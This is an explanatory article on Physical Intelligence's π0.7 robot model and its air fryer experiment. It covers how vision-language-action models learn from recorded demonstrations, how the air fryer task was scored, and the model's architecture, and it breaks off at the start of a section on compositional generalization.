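# The π0.7 air fryer experiment and compositional generalization in robots

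## Robot models that take instructions in words

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. π0.7 is a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. With a person talking it through the steps, it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task nobody had collected training data for. In its release announcement, *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence describes such results as the first signs of compositional generalization, which means roughly that the model combined skills it had learned separately. How surprising this is depends on how such models learn and what earlier ones could do.

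### Learning from recorded movements

Most VLAs learn largely by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, which roboticists call teleoperation, while a computer records, moment by moment, the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the commands that moved them. Each recorded attempt is called an episode, and a human annotator adds a description such as "clean up the kitchen".

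Training turns a large stock of episodes into a policy, the rule that chooses the robot's next movements from what it observes. In a VLA the neural network is the policy. The technical paper on the model, by Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), *π0.7*, gives the aim of training as a formula. Slightly simplified, the aim is to make

log π(a | o, C)

as large as possible on average over the recorded data. Here π is the policy, o the most recent observations, C the instruction and anything else that comes with it, and a the short run of movements that followed in the recording. The expression π(a | o, C) is the probability that the policy assigns to those movements. So training adjusts the network until, given the images and the instruction from some moment in an episode, its most likely output is close to what the human operator did next.

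The formula does not include a reward for finishing the task. A policy becomes good at a task because the recordings show people doing it well, and training gives the network little guidance on tasks unlike any in the recordings. Ai and colleagues note that if the robot always did the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on those episodes will often repeat that behavior regardless of the instruction.

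For a long time, then, each new task required new episodes, which are slow to make. Lee (2026) recounts in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that Google built three test kitchens for its own robot models. Over 17 months, workers teleoperated 13 robots through more than 130,000 attempts, or about 600 per robot per month. These attempts covered only a short list of skills, such as picking up an object, knocking one over and opening a drawer.

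Fine-tuning reduced the burden but did not remove it. Fine-tuning means taking a network already trained on broad data and training it further on a smaller set, usually for one job. According to Ai and colleagues, earlier VLAs often needed this even for instructions in their training data, because they could not carry out all of them fluently without it.

This practice continues. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), published when Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers in October 2026, describes a routine that the company's early partners shared. They collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it on the robot, and used the failures to decide which data to collect next. One developer, the robot maker Almond, repeated these steps for four days to get a model that lets its two-armed robot smooth the edges of spacers, small parts used in the robot's own assembly.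 In a zero-shot attempt, by contrast, the robot tries a task without any training on it.

### Starting from the web

Developers also used to fine-tune language models for one kind of problem at a time. In 2020, GPT-3 showed that a single model trained on enough text could translate, answer trivia questions and do many other tasks without separate training for each. Robotics could not simply copy this approach, because there is no collection of robot movement data comparable to the text on the web.

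One early way around the shortage was to split the work between two networks. In March 2023 Google announced PaLM-E, a model trained on images and text that produced robot commands in English, such as "move the blue block to the left". A second, smaller network on the robot turned each command into movement. The smaller network had not learned from the web, so what PaLM-E had learned there could affect the robot's movements only through the commands.

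In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) removed the second network. They started from vision-language models, networks that learn from web images and text to caption pictures and answer questions about them, and trained these further to output movements directly. Most of the web material came from a collection of about a billion image-and-text pairs, or several thousand for every robot episode Google had recorded. A captioned picture and a stretch of robot movement are different units, but the web collection was much larger by any measure. The paper introduced the name "vision-language-action model", and both the name and the approach soon became standard in the industry.

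Brohan and colleagues represented robot movements as text. At each step, the robot's gripper can shift along three axes, turn about three axes, and open or close. They divided the range of each of these seven quantities into 256 numbered intervals and added an eighth number to signal whether the task is over. Each movement thus became a string of eight numbers, which the network could produce just as it produces words. They could then train the network as language models are ordinarily trained, to predict the next piece of text. On robot episodes, this amounts to training it to imitate the operator.

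To control the robot, the network received a camera image and a question about what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction. It output eight numbers, the robot moved a little, and the cycle repeated with a new image. The largest version ran one to three cycles a second. Brohan and colleagues kept training the network on the original web data alongside the robot episodes so that it would retain the concepts it had already learned.

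### What web training gave RT-2

The demonstration people remember involved a can of Coca-Cola and framed photographs of three celebrities. When the robot was told to move the can to Taylor Swift, it took the can to her picture. Karol Hausman, a member of the RT-2 team, pointed out in an interview that Lee quotes that no robot episode had featured her. The model learned what she looks like from the web and how to move the can from the robot data, which had many examples of moving one object near another.

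Brohan and colleagues tested the effect more systematically in about 6,000 trials. They compared RT-2 with other models, including RT-1, an earlier Google model that was trained on the same robot data but did not start from a vision-language model. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Tasks from the robot data | New objects, backgrounds and places | Instructions that need web knowledge |
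|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 92 | 32 | 17 |
| RT-2, 55 billion parameters | 91 | 62 | 60 |
| RT-2, 12 billion parameters | 93 | 62 | 40 |

The last column covers instructions such as pushing a can onto a heart symbol or moving a banana near "the sum of two plus one".

Web training made no visible difference on familiar tasks, though RT-1's 92% success rate had left little room for improvement. It nearly doubled the success rate with new objects and surroundings. Part of that gain could come from RT-2's size, because RT-1 had only 35 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. But a version of RT-2 with five billion parameters and no web-trained starting point succeeded in only 9% of the unfamiliar cases, well below the much smaller RT-1. The same network reached 42% when it started from web training, and 44% when the web data also stayed in the mix. Going from five to 55 billion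 parameters then added almost twenty points. A large network therefore seems to help only if it first learns from a large amount of data.

The gains were uneven. Both versions of RT-2 succeeded only about a third of the time at an office desk with monitors, the hardest of the new settings.

### What it did not give

Nearly all the unfamiliar test instructions asked the robot to pick something up or put it somewhere. The object or the room was new, but the action was usually familiar. RT-2 did badly when a request called for a movement outside the robot data. Brohan and colleagues give the examples of wiping with a towel, folding a towel, using tools and grasping an object by a particular part, such as its handle. In a separate tabletop setting, where the training data showed the robot pushing a small set of blocks, RT-2 moved to the correct new object but could not control it, and a pen rolled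 off the table.

The RT-2 researchers write that, as they had expected, web training did not enable the robot to perform new motions. Its physical skills were limited to those in the robot episodes, but it learned to use them in new situations. The researchers attribute this limit to the robot data, which varied a good deal in objects but very little in skills. If they are right, recording a wider range of skills might help robots perform new motions, much as web data had helped with recognition, but they could not test this with the data they had.

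### From π0 to π0.7

Hausman was one of five roboticists who left Google and co-founded Physical Intelligence in 2024 with academics from Stanford and Berkeley. The company says it aims to build a model that can control any robot to do any task. According to Bloomberg's sources, by late October 2026 it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion and had no revenue yet (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

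Physical Intelligence released its first general policy, π0, in October 2024. It learned from many tasks on several kinds of robot. π0.5 followed in April 2025 and could clean up kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. π0.6 came later that year, along with π\*0.6, a group of specialists for single jobs such as making espresso or folding laundry. The specialists learned by reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises and training favours the more successful attempts. π0.7, released on 16 April 2026, is a single general model again. In the company's own tests, it performs about as well as the specialists on their own tasks without being fine-tuned for any of them.

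### Recognising a new thing and doing a new thing

Researchers use "unseen" in different ways. In the RT-2 tests it described objects, backgrounds and rooms. Ai and colleagues also apply it to tasks for which nobody deliberately collected episodes. They concede that it is hard to be certain a task is unseen when the dataset is this large and varied, since it may contain related behaviour under a different label or as an incidental part of another task.

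Brohan and colleagues asked one version of RT-2 which object on the table would serve as an improvised hammer, and the robot picked up the rock. The choice drew on knowledge that no robot episode contained, but the movement was familiar, because the robot data included many examples of picking things up. Hitting a nail with the rock would probably have been harder, because RT-2 did poorly at tool use.

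Ai and colleagues describe the field before π0.7 in much the same way. They write that earlier models could reach for an object whose name was new to them, but that performing new tasks had "proven elusive". Hausman, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine co-wrote both papers, so they are partly describing the limits of their own earlier work. The air fryer claim concerns performing a new task. A model may well recognize an air fryer in a camera image, thanks to pictures on the web, and still fail to produce the movements that open the basket.

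## What the robot did with the air fryer

Physical Intelligence ran the air fryer task in three ways, with π0.7 producing the robot's movements each time. In the first, the robot received a single command. In the second, a person talked it through the steps. In the third, a second neural network trained on those coaching sessions gave the instructions instead.

### The task and the scoring

An air fryer is a small countertop oven. The one in this experiment had a basket that pulled out by a handle. The company used a mobile robot with two arms, each ending in a gripper with two parallel jaws. The robot had one camera facing forward, one facing backward, and one on each wrist. According to Ai and colleagues, both the surroundings and the task were new to the model.

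They award one point for each of four steps:

- opening the air fryer
- picking up the sweet potato
- placing it in the air fryer
- closing the air fryer

Task progress is the share of these points that the robot earns. If it puts the potato in the basket but leaves the fryer open, it scores 75%.

The robot gets no credit for switching the fryer on, setting a temperature or cooking the potato, so a perfect attempt ends with a raw sweet potato in a closed fryer. It is therefore wrong to say that the robot cooked a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues describe the task as using an air fryer "to cook a sweet potato", and Physical Intelligence uses almost the same words in its release announcement, but neither the paper nor the announcement reports that the robot turned the fryer on. The company's command to the robot, "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", describes the task more accurately.

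The robot would have needed another skill to operate the controls, since pressing a button or turning a dial is quite unlike pulling out a basket. In one of two companion tasks, the robot toasts half a bagel in a toaster oven and does have to turn a knob to start the toasting. In the other, it empties eight fake fries from an air fryer onto a plate. The table gives the scoring for all three tasks.

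| Task | Steps that earn a point | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Loading an air fryer | Open the fryer; pick up the sweet potato; place it in the fryer; close the fryer | 4 |
| Unloading an air fryer | Get all the fries out of the fryer; get all the fries onto the plate | 2 |
| Toasting a bagel | Open the oven; insert the bagel; close the oven; turn the knob; fetch a plate from an overhead cabinet; take out the toast; put it on the plate | 7 |

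The same percentage means different things on different tasks. Missing one step lowers the score by 25 percentage points when loading the fryer, 50 when unloading it and about 14 when toasting the bagel. If the unloading rule is taken literally, a robot that tips only seven of the eight fries onto the plate earns no point for that step. But on the longer bagel task, a robot can earn most of the points without ever managing to turn the knob.

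Task progress also doesn't show how often the robot finished. An average of 75% on the loading task could come from a robot that leaves the fryer open every time, or from one that completes three attempts out of four and achieves nothing in the fourth. The second robot would be far more useful. Ai and colleagues report both task progress and success rate for some other tasks. When π0.7 folded T-shirts on a robot for which it had no folding data, it made 85.6% task progress but succeeded in 80% of attempts. For the air fryer and bagel tasks, they report only task progress.

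### A single command

When told only to load the air fryer, the robot did part of the task after a few false starts but did not finish. Physical Intelligence shows this in a video and calls it "a reasonable attempt". In the technical paper, Ai and colleagues write that simply asking for a long, unfamiliar task like this one "would not work", because such tasks have several stages and can take up to five minutes. *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, an outside account from The Decoder, also reports that the model fails without guidance.

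These descriptions are all consistent with a robot that does something relevant and then gets stuck. The attempt failed in that the potato did not end up in a closed fryer, but the video suggests that the model had learned something about how to use an air fryer.

Ai and colleagues give no score for the uncoached attempt on the four-point scale, which could have shown how much of the task the robot managed. Every result in their main comparison on the loading task comes from a coached robot. So there is no figure for how much coaching helped with loading the fryer, and the company says only that the robot then did the task "much more effectively". The video shows a single attempt, and the company does not say whether it was typical.

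It is less clear why the single command failed. π0.7 managed several shorter tasks from one command, again without any data collected for them, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press and scooping rice into a rice cooker. The rice task has three scored steps (picking up the scooper, scooping the rice and pouring it in), only one fewer than loading the air fryer, so the number of steps probably doesn't fully explain the failure. The rice cooker was also already open, so the robot did not have to open and close an unfamiliar appliance or keep track of whether it had done so. Ai and colleagues did not test these possible explanations separately.

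### Talking the robot through it

In language coaching, a person gives the robot one subtask instruction at a time and watches what it does. Ai and colleagues illustrate the air fryer session with five instructions: grasp the fryer's handle with the left hand, open the fryer with that hand, pick up the sweet potato with the right hand, put the potato into the fryer, and close the fryer.

The instructions cover every step that earns a point, and the first two are both about opening the fryer. So the robot did not have to decide what to do next or, for the early steps, which arm to use. It still had to find the handle in its camera images and produce all the movements, including closing the gripper around the handle, pulling the basket out far enough, and letting go of the potato in the right place. Physical Intelligence says this is "harder than it seems", because the model has to connect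 each detailed instruction to the right part of the scene.

Unlike a teleoperator, a coach does not steer the robot's arms, so a coaching session gives the company a timed list of instructions rather than human movements to imitate. Ai and colleagues stress that none of the models they compared had any recorded movements from these tasks.

The researchers coached four systems through all three kitchen tasks: π0.5, π0.6, π0.7, and π0.7 with subgoal images, which are generated pictures of how the scene should look at the end of the current step. The two older models did very poorly. π0.7 did much better on all three tasks, and better still with the subgoal images. The paper plots these scores as bars but doesn't give the percentages.

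Ai and colleagues write that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it saw in training, but 60–80% of the time on unseen tasks or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. They do not break this range down by task. If it applies to loading the air fryer with a person telling the robot each step, the robot would fail to finish in 20–40% of attempts.

The older models scored poorly even when a person talked them through the task, which shows that coaching was not enough by itself. π0.6 was only months older than π0.7, came from the same company and also took instructions in words, but coaching helped it little.

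Ai and colleagues say this happened because the earlier models generally could not follow the coach's instructions well enough. In a separate experiment that supports this explanation, they tested the models in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. The models received 14 sequences of three to six instructions, including tidying up, interacting with furniture and cleaning up spills. π0.7 carried out a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6.

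Yet all of the models, including the older ones, succeeded with simple requests such as "pick up the spoon" in a tabletop test. "Pick up the sweet potato" is hardly more difficult to understand, and it is worth a quarter of the points in the air fryer task. The older models may have managed that step and failed with the fryer, or the new surroundings may have made them fail from the start. Scores for each step would show which happened, but the paper gives only totals.

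The comparison also does not show which of π0.7's improvements made the difference. The newer model learned from broader data with more detailed descriptions, and it has a memory of recent camera images, which the basic π0.6 lacked. Ai and colleagues do not describe any rules for the coaches. A coach who may repeat or rephrase an instruction after a failure can rescue an attempt that a fixed script would not. A coach who knows which model is running could give the newer one more help. This seems unlikely to account for such a large gap, but it could affect its size.

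### Running without a coach

After several coaching sessions, the company used the recorded instructions to fine-tune a copy of π0.7 as a high-level policy to replace the coach. This policy uses the scene, the overall task and the instructions so far to produce the next instruction, which π0.7 carries out as it would a coach's. The robot could then do the air fryer task without a coach, and the company had not collected any new teleoperated episodes.

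Ai and colleagues compared the autonomous and coached versions on five tasks. Three were the kitchen tasks in the table above. The other two were scooping rice into the rice cooker and moving a plate of frozen food from a microwave to a refrigerator, the reverse of a task in the training data. They report that the autonomous version roughly matched the coached one on all five, but they again show the scores only as bars.

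Physical Intelligence concludes that the robot "has effectively learned the task from language coaching". This is fair if "the task" means the order of the steps and when to move from one to the next. The high-level policy learned both from the coaching sessions. The sessions did not teach π0.7 a better way to grip the handle or pull out the basket. If π0.7 had been unable to open the fryer when a coach told it to, a high-level policy that gave the same instruction would not have helped.

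The autonomous version is therefore no longer fully zero-shot. The movements still came from a model with no recorded demonstrations of the task, but the high-level policy had trained on this very task. Coaching may still be a good way to teach a robot a new chore, because talking to a robot takes less skill and equipment than steering it. How good depends on whether it takes five sessions or five hundred, and the company says only that it coached the robot "multiple times".

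The autonomous result weakens the doubt that the coached robot succeeded only because a person was supervising it closely. A human coach can watch the robot, wait until the basket is fully open and correct a mistake as soon as it happens. If the robot had depended on this supervision, it should have done clearly worse without the coach, but the paper reports that it did not. However, the high-level policy also sees the scene and had learned from sessions in which a person was reacting to it, so it could have learned some of the same corrections.

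It is also not quite certain that the two versions differed only in who gave the instructions. In the company's video of the autonomous run, π0.7 receives subgoal images along with the instructions. The labels in the paper's comparison refer to coaching and autonomy but not images. If only the autonomous robot had the images, they could have made up for somewhat worse instructions.

A larger problem is that Ai and colleagues do not say how many attempts these averages are based on, though they do give such numbers for the shirt-folding study, in which ten human operators made three attempts each. The omission matters a great deal for the claim that the autonomous robot roughly matched the coached one, because a small number of attempts can easily hide a real difference. It matters less for the difference between π0.7 and the older models, which was large and appeared on all three kitchen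 tasks.

Suppose each version tried to load the fryer ten times. Each could earn up to 40 points, with each point worth 2.5 percentage points. If the robot failed to open the basket in one attempt and so could only pick up the potato, its average would fall by 7.5 percentage points. One complete failure on the unloading task would lower the average for that task by ten percentage points.

Or suppose the coached robot would finish the task 90% of the time in the long run and the autonomous one 70%. If each made ten attempts, the autonomous robot would still match or beat the coached one in about one in five such comparisons. Similar results on five tasks are stronger evidence than on one, so a drop that large on every task is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. But a smaller drop, or a large one on the air fryer task alone, could have been missed.

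The paper also does not report testing the autonomous robot with a different fryer or in a different kitchen from those used in the coaching. The published results therefore do not show whether the high-level policy learned to direct the loading of air fryers in general or only a sequence that works for one fryer on one counter.

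## How π0.7 turns an instruction into movement

π0.7 uses two connected neural networks to turn a coach's instruction, such as "open the air fryer", into the target positions that the robot's motors need for every joint 50 times a second. Two other networks can supply part of its input. A high-level policy can give instructions in place of the coach, and a world model can generate subgoal images.

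### The backbone and the action expert

The backbone, the larger of the two networks inside π0.7, processes the camera images and the text. It began as Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google with about four billion parameters. Physical Intelligence then trained it further on robot data, as Google had done for RT-2.

The smaller network, called the action expert, has 860 million parameters and produces the movements. It can use the numbers that the backbone computes while processing the scene and the instruction, so it does not have to interpret the images itself.

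RT-2 wrote out one movement at a time as text and managed at most three a second. The action expert produces 50 movements together, which roboticists call an action chunk. At 50 movements a second, a chunk covers one second. Each movement is a list of numbers. *π0* (2024) explains that in the company's first model the list had 18 entries, enough for two six-jointed arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down. A chunk of 50 such lists contains 900 numbers, which have to fit together for the arms to move smoothly.

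Lee reports that the model tended to get worse when the company let corrections from the action expert flow back into the backbone, so training blocks those corrections. The backbone instead learns to predict the movements in a compressed, text-like code that the robot does not use when it runs. Blocking the corrections probably helps with an unfamiliar appliance, since most of what π0.7 has learned from the web about air fryers should be in the backbone.

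### A few seconds of memory

Many robot models choose each movement using only the current camera images, so if the robot's arm moves in front of the fryer's handle, the handle disappears from the input. π0.7 also receives earlier images, up to six frames per camera, taken one second apart.

The model would be too slow if its backbone had to process every frame in full, so π0.7 uses a method from *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026). The image encoder cuts each frame into small patches and compares them with one another in a series of layers. In every fourth layer, *MEM* also lets each patch draw on the patch in the same position in earlier frames. The encoder then passes only the current frame's patches to the backbone. These patches now contain information from the earlier frames, but the backbone receives no more input than it would for a single image.

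The method of Torne and colleagues also reduces the work inside those layers. With n patches per image and K frames, comparing every patch with every other patch in every frame takes about n²K² comparisons. Their method takes about Kn² + nK², which is roughly a sixth as many for six frames with many patches each.

They argue that such a short memory helps with objects hidden behind the arm and with failed grasps, since the robot can change its grip if recent images show that the object slipped. The memory is too short to cover a whole kitchen task. A minute after opening the fryer, the robot can tell that the fryer is open only if the basket is still in view or something else in the input records that it was opened.

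### How random numbers become a movement

The action expert uses flow matching, a technique also used to generate images and video. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them over a few steps until they form a plausible chunk of movements.

To train it, the computer takes a recorded chunk A and a list of random numbers ε of the same length, and mixes them:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The number τ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the proportions. At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded chunk. The network receives the mixture, τ and the information from the backbone. From these it has to predict A − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the recording. Training makes the squared error of this prediction as small as possible. (The original paper, *π0*, prints the difference the other way round, but its own rule for generating movements works only with A − ε.)

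Suppose one entry in the list sets how far the gripper opens. The recorded value is 0.8 and the random number is −0.2. Halfway between them, the mixture is 0.3, and the correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0.

When the robot runs, it has no recording to aim for. The action expert starts with fresh noise, predicts a direction, moves part of the way and predicts again. π0.7 does this in five steps, each covering a fifth of the distance, so a value that started at −0.2 with a constant direction of 1.0 would end at 0.8. In practice, the predicted direction changes a little from step to step. The first π0 model used ten steps. *ScaleVLA* (2026) applies the same method in four steps to a model of 552 billion parameters, about a hundred times the size of π0.7.

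Starting from noise helps because people do the same task in different ways. Some operators might grip a handle with the gripper upright and others with it flat. A network trained with squared error to predict the movement directly would tend towards the average, a gripper tilted at 45 degrees, which may not fit the handle at all. With flow matching, the random start helps determine which of the two grips the robot uses. The first step may still point somewhere in the middle, but once the unfinished chunk is closer to one grip, the later steps move it the rest of the way.

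### The training objective in full

In full, the training objective of Ai and colleagues, which appeared earlier in simplified form, is:

max over θ of E_D [ log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t) ]

- θ stands for the model's parameters, the roughly five billion numbers that training adjusts.
- D is the training dataset, and E_D means the average over the examples in it.
- t is a moment in an episode, and a_{t:t+H} is the chunk of H movements that the robot made from that moment on. Here H is 50.
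- o_{t−T:t} is what the robot observed over the preceding stretch of time T, namely its camera images and joint positions.
- π_θ is the policy with those parameters, and C_t is the context at moment t.

The logarithm heavily penalizes the model for giving almost no probability to an action the robot actually took. Because flow matching does not calculate this probability directly, training instead raises an approximate lower bound on it by reducing the prediction error described above.

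The same formula would fit the company's earlier models, π0, π0.5 and π0.6, but in those C_t was only a short text. Most of what is new in π0.7 is in C_t, and Ai and colleagues describe their contribution as a way of using more varied data rather than a new architecture.

### What the context contains

The context can have five parts. The table gives an example of each part for when the robot opens the air fryer, and shows how often each is left out during training.

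| Part | Example | Left out in training |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "load a sweet potato into the air fryer" | No rate given |
| Subtask instruction | "open the air fryer" | In 30% of the examples that have subgoal images |
| Subgoal images | The basket pulled out, as the front and wrist cameras would show it | In 75% of examples |
| Episode metadata | Speed 2000, quality 5, mistake false | All of it in 15% of examples, and each label separately in 5% |
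| Control mode | Joint | Never |

The task stays the same throughout an attempt, while the subtask instruction changes from step to step. To teach the model both levels of instruction, annotators divided recordings into segments and described what the robot did in each.

Subgoal images give the robot details that a verbal instruction omits. Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" does not specify how to grasp the handle. An image from the wrist camera's view can show where the gripper should be, and one from the front camera's view can show how far the door should be open.

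Episode metadata describes how well an attempt went. The speed label is the length of the episode in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500, so "2000" means about 40 seconds at 50 steps a second. Human annotators score the overall quality from 1 to 5 and mark the segments in which the robot made a mistake, such as missing an object or doing the wrong subtask.

The control mode is a label that specifies which kind of numbers the model should produce. In joint mode, each movement consists of a target for every joint. In end-effector mode, it consists of a target position and angle for the gripper, and ordinary software calculates the joint positions. The model needs the label every time because the same numbers would mean different things in the two modes.

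### Why training leaves parts out

The researchers leave parts out at random during training so that π0.7 learns to work with whichever of the five it gets. A model that always had all five in training would have no experience with inputs that were missing one. The random omissions let the researchers coach the same model through the air fryer task both with and without subgoal images.

The images are left out most often, for a different reason. Given a picture of the current scene and one of the scene a little later, the model only has to work out which movement connects them. Ai and colleagues found that this made training much faster, so they included the images in only a quarter of the examples. They don't spell out the risk, but it is probably that a model that always had the images could do well in training while learning little about what the words mean, and would then respond poorly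 when a coach gave it only words.

In 30% of the examples with subgoal images, or 7.5% of all examples, the subtask instruction is missing, so the model must act on the images and the general task description. Metadata is included much more often than subgoal images. If the separate omissions are independent, all three metadata labels are present in about 73% of examples.

Training also leaves out the earlier camera frames 30% of the time and, if there is a rear camera, leaves out its image at the same rate.

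These omissions allow a further trick when the robot runs. The model can calculate each flow-matching step twice, with the metadata and without it, and then exaggerate the difference:

step used = step with metadata + β × (step with metadata − step without it)

If the label "quality 5" shifts the movement slightly in one direction, this formula shifts it further in that direction. Ai and colleagues set β between 1.3 and 2.2 and use the formula to improve performance on dexterous tasks. The method is optional, and they do not say whether they used it for the air fryer.

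### Learning from bad attempts

Developers of robot models usually try to train on clean demonstrations. Ai and colleagues also trained π0.7 on failed and clumsy demonstrations, and on recordings of robots run by earlier models, including the π\*0.6 specialists.

Imitating such a mixture is risky. Without metadata, what the model learns can be written as

π(a | o, ℓ) = Σ_m p(m | o, ℓ) π(a | o, ℓ, m)

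where ℓ is the instruction, m is a possible set of metadata labels, and the sum runs over all of them. The model's behaviour is then a blend of good and bad attempts in the proportions in which they occur in the data. If a third of the recorded attempts to grasp a certain handle miss it, a perfect imitator will miss about a third of the time.

Flow matching does not solve this problem, because it can keep two ways of gripping a handle distinct but does not favor the one that works. When the context includes metadata labels, the model learns each term π(a | o, ℓ, m) separately, and at run time the company selects the good one by setting quality to 5 and mistake to false. The bad episodes can still be useful, because a failed attempt may contain a good approach to the handle before the slip, and it shows the robot in situations that a flawless demonstration would never reach.

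The researchers set the robot's target speed using the 15th percentile of the episode lengths recorded for a task, so that it aims to be faster than most of the recordings. This rule cannot apply directly to loading an air fryer, which has no recorded episodes of its own, and the paper does not explain how they chose the speed there. The model also had no examples of good or bad attempts at this task, so to use the quality label it would have to rely on what it learned about quality from other tasks.

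Ai and colleagues tested whether the labels help on a familiar task, folding T-shirts and shorts. They rated the human operators' recordings by speed and fold quality, then made four training sets from the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80%, and all of them. They trained two models from scratch on each set, one with metadata and one without.

Each larger set had more data but lower average quality. The models with metadata kept improving as the sets grew, while those without it could get worse when lower-quality recordings were added. Both models in each pair learned from the same recordings, so the recordings cannot explain the gap between them.

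This is good evidence that the labels make mediocre data usable, at least for laundry. In a second comparison, covering two laundry tasks, espresso making and box building, the full model did better on all four than both a version without metadata and a version that had never trained on recordings of models at work. The gap was clearest in successes per hour. But the robot had trained on all of these tasks, and neither experiment measures how much the metadata contributed to loading the air fryer.

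### Generating pictures of the next step

For a new task, there are no photographs of how each step should end, so a world model, here an image generator, creates substitutes. It takes the current images from three cameras, the subtask instruction and the metadata, and generates one subgoal image for each camera.

Ai and colleagues built it from BAGEL, an existing model with 14 billion parameters that can interpret, edit and generate images. Half of the network handles the meaning of the pictures and words, while the other half handles fine visual detail and produces the new image. The researchers trained the model further on segments of robot episodes, teaching it to produce the last frame of each segment. They used flow matching, the same method that teaches the action expert to produce movements.

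The researchers chose only segments with especially accurate labels. Timing matters because if a segment labelled "open the air fryer" continued until the robot had picked up the potato, the world model would learn the wrong ending. The training data also included videos people recorded from their own point of view, other videos, and collections of edited images.

A separate image generator can help because of the extra material it learns from. Robot recordings are scarce, and few of them involve air fryers. Pictures and videos of people using kitchen appliances are plentiful, but they don't contain joint positions that a robot could copy. An image generator doesn't need joint positions, so it can learn from ordinary pictures that an air fryer's basket slides out towards the user, and show this in an image of the kitchen in front of the robot. π0.7 then has to produce a movement that leads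 from the present scene to the pictured one, and it can use what it has learned from pulling on other handles.

How much the subgoal images help depends on the task. They were critical for moving food from the microwave to the refrigerator. On short new tasks, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, π0.7 did about equally well with words alone. The images helped with the air fryer, but coaching also worked without them.

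Generated images can contain errors, and a model trained only on real photographs might follow them badly, so Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on both. A quarter of the real images came from the end of a segment, and the rest came from a random moment up to four seconds ahead. The world model produced the generated images, so π0.7 trained on the kind of image it would later receive.

### Turning coaching sessions into a high-level policy

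The high-level policy has the same architecture as π0.7 but produces text instead of movements. It learns from recorded coaching sessions, which contain the camera images, the earlier instructions and the coach's next instruction at each moment. In the air fryer session, one example might pair an image of the open basket, and a history that ends with "open the air fryer", with the instruction to pick up the sweet potato. Because the policy only has to predict text, Ai and colleagues needed no new teleoperated episodes to train it.

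The list of earlier instructions also makes up for the short visual memory by distinguishing moments that look almost alike. For example, the cameras may show the same closed fryer before the robot loads the potato and after it closes the basket with the potato inside, but the instructions so far will differ. The list records only the instructions from the coach or the policy, so the policy depends on the images to determine whether the robot carried them out.

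### "Open the air fryer", step by step

Ai and colleagues use a short procedure, Algorithm 1, to describe how the parts work together. For simplicity, suppose the first instruction is "open the air fryer", although the real session began with grasping the handle.

The procedure starts with the camera images, the task, the metadata and the control mode. The coach or the high-level policy supplies the subtask instruction. The world model then generates the first subgoal images, which show the basket pulled out. This takes about 1.25 seconds on four Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. With all five parts of the context in place, π0.7 produces its first chunk of 50 movements.

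From here, a loop sends the robot one movement every 20 milliseconds. A simple controller pushes the joints towards the target positions, and the left arm starts to reach for the handle.

The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 movements of each chunk, depending on the setting, before π0.7 produces a new chunk from fresh camera images. This happens every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, so if the gripper slips off the handle, the next chunk can begin with a correction. A robot that finished every chunk might keep pulling for most of a second after the slip.

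π0.7 also takes time to produce a chunk, up to 127 milliseconds on one H100 when it uses memory and subgoal images. Meanwhile, the robot makes about six more movements from the old chunk. If the new chunk didn't account for them, the arm could jerk when it switched chunks, so the model receives the remaining movements of the old chunk as an extra input and continues from them. In training, the researchers simulated delays of up to 12 movements, or 240 milliseconds.

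The subgoal images change more slowly. The world model generates new ones when the subtask instruction changes or four seconds after the last ones. The robot keeps moving while the new images are generated. Because π0.7 uses the latest input available, it may work for a second or so with a new instruction and images that still belong to the old one.

If opening the fryer takes six seconds, the robot makes 300 movements. It needs 12 chunks if it uses 25 movements from each, or 20 chunks if it uses 15. It starts with one set of subgoal images and switches to another after just over five seconds.

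The algorithm doesn't check whether the fryer is open. It keeps producing movements for "open the air fryer" until a different instruction arrives, so the coach or the high-level policy has to determine when the basket is out far enough for the potato.

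## What compositional generalization means

Compositional generalization is success on new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a robot that has learned to open drawers and close air fryers would show it by opening an air fryer. The idea comes from the study of language, where researchers can list the parts and their combinations exactly, which is much harder to do for tasks in a kitchen.

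### From sentences to learners

In linguistics and philosophy, the principle of compositionality holds that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) explains that supporters use the principle to account for two human abilities. People can understand an enormous number of sentences the first time they encounter them (productivity), and people who understand some sentences can usually understand others that rearrange the same parts (systematicity). The principle can also apply outside language, as it does with road signs. A red circle with a diagonal bar means much the same over a left-turn arrow as over a truck, so a driver who knows what the symbol means on one sign can work out the other.

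The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn introduced the term "systematicity" in a 1988 paper that argued against neural networks as models of the mind. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with the classic example that anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". By contrast, a tourist who has memorized a phrase book may know how to ask for coffee but not for tea. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that people do not know their own language this way, and that networks that learn only statistical associations could not explain why.

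Hupkes and colleagues argue that any model that handles sentences outside its training data must be building them from some parts by some rule. They therefore think it more useful to find out whether the model's parts and rules are the ones people take the language to have.

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) defines the ability for machine learning. The learner encounters all the necessary parts during training, then has to succeed systematically on test examples that combine them differently.

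### The "jump" test

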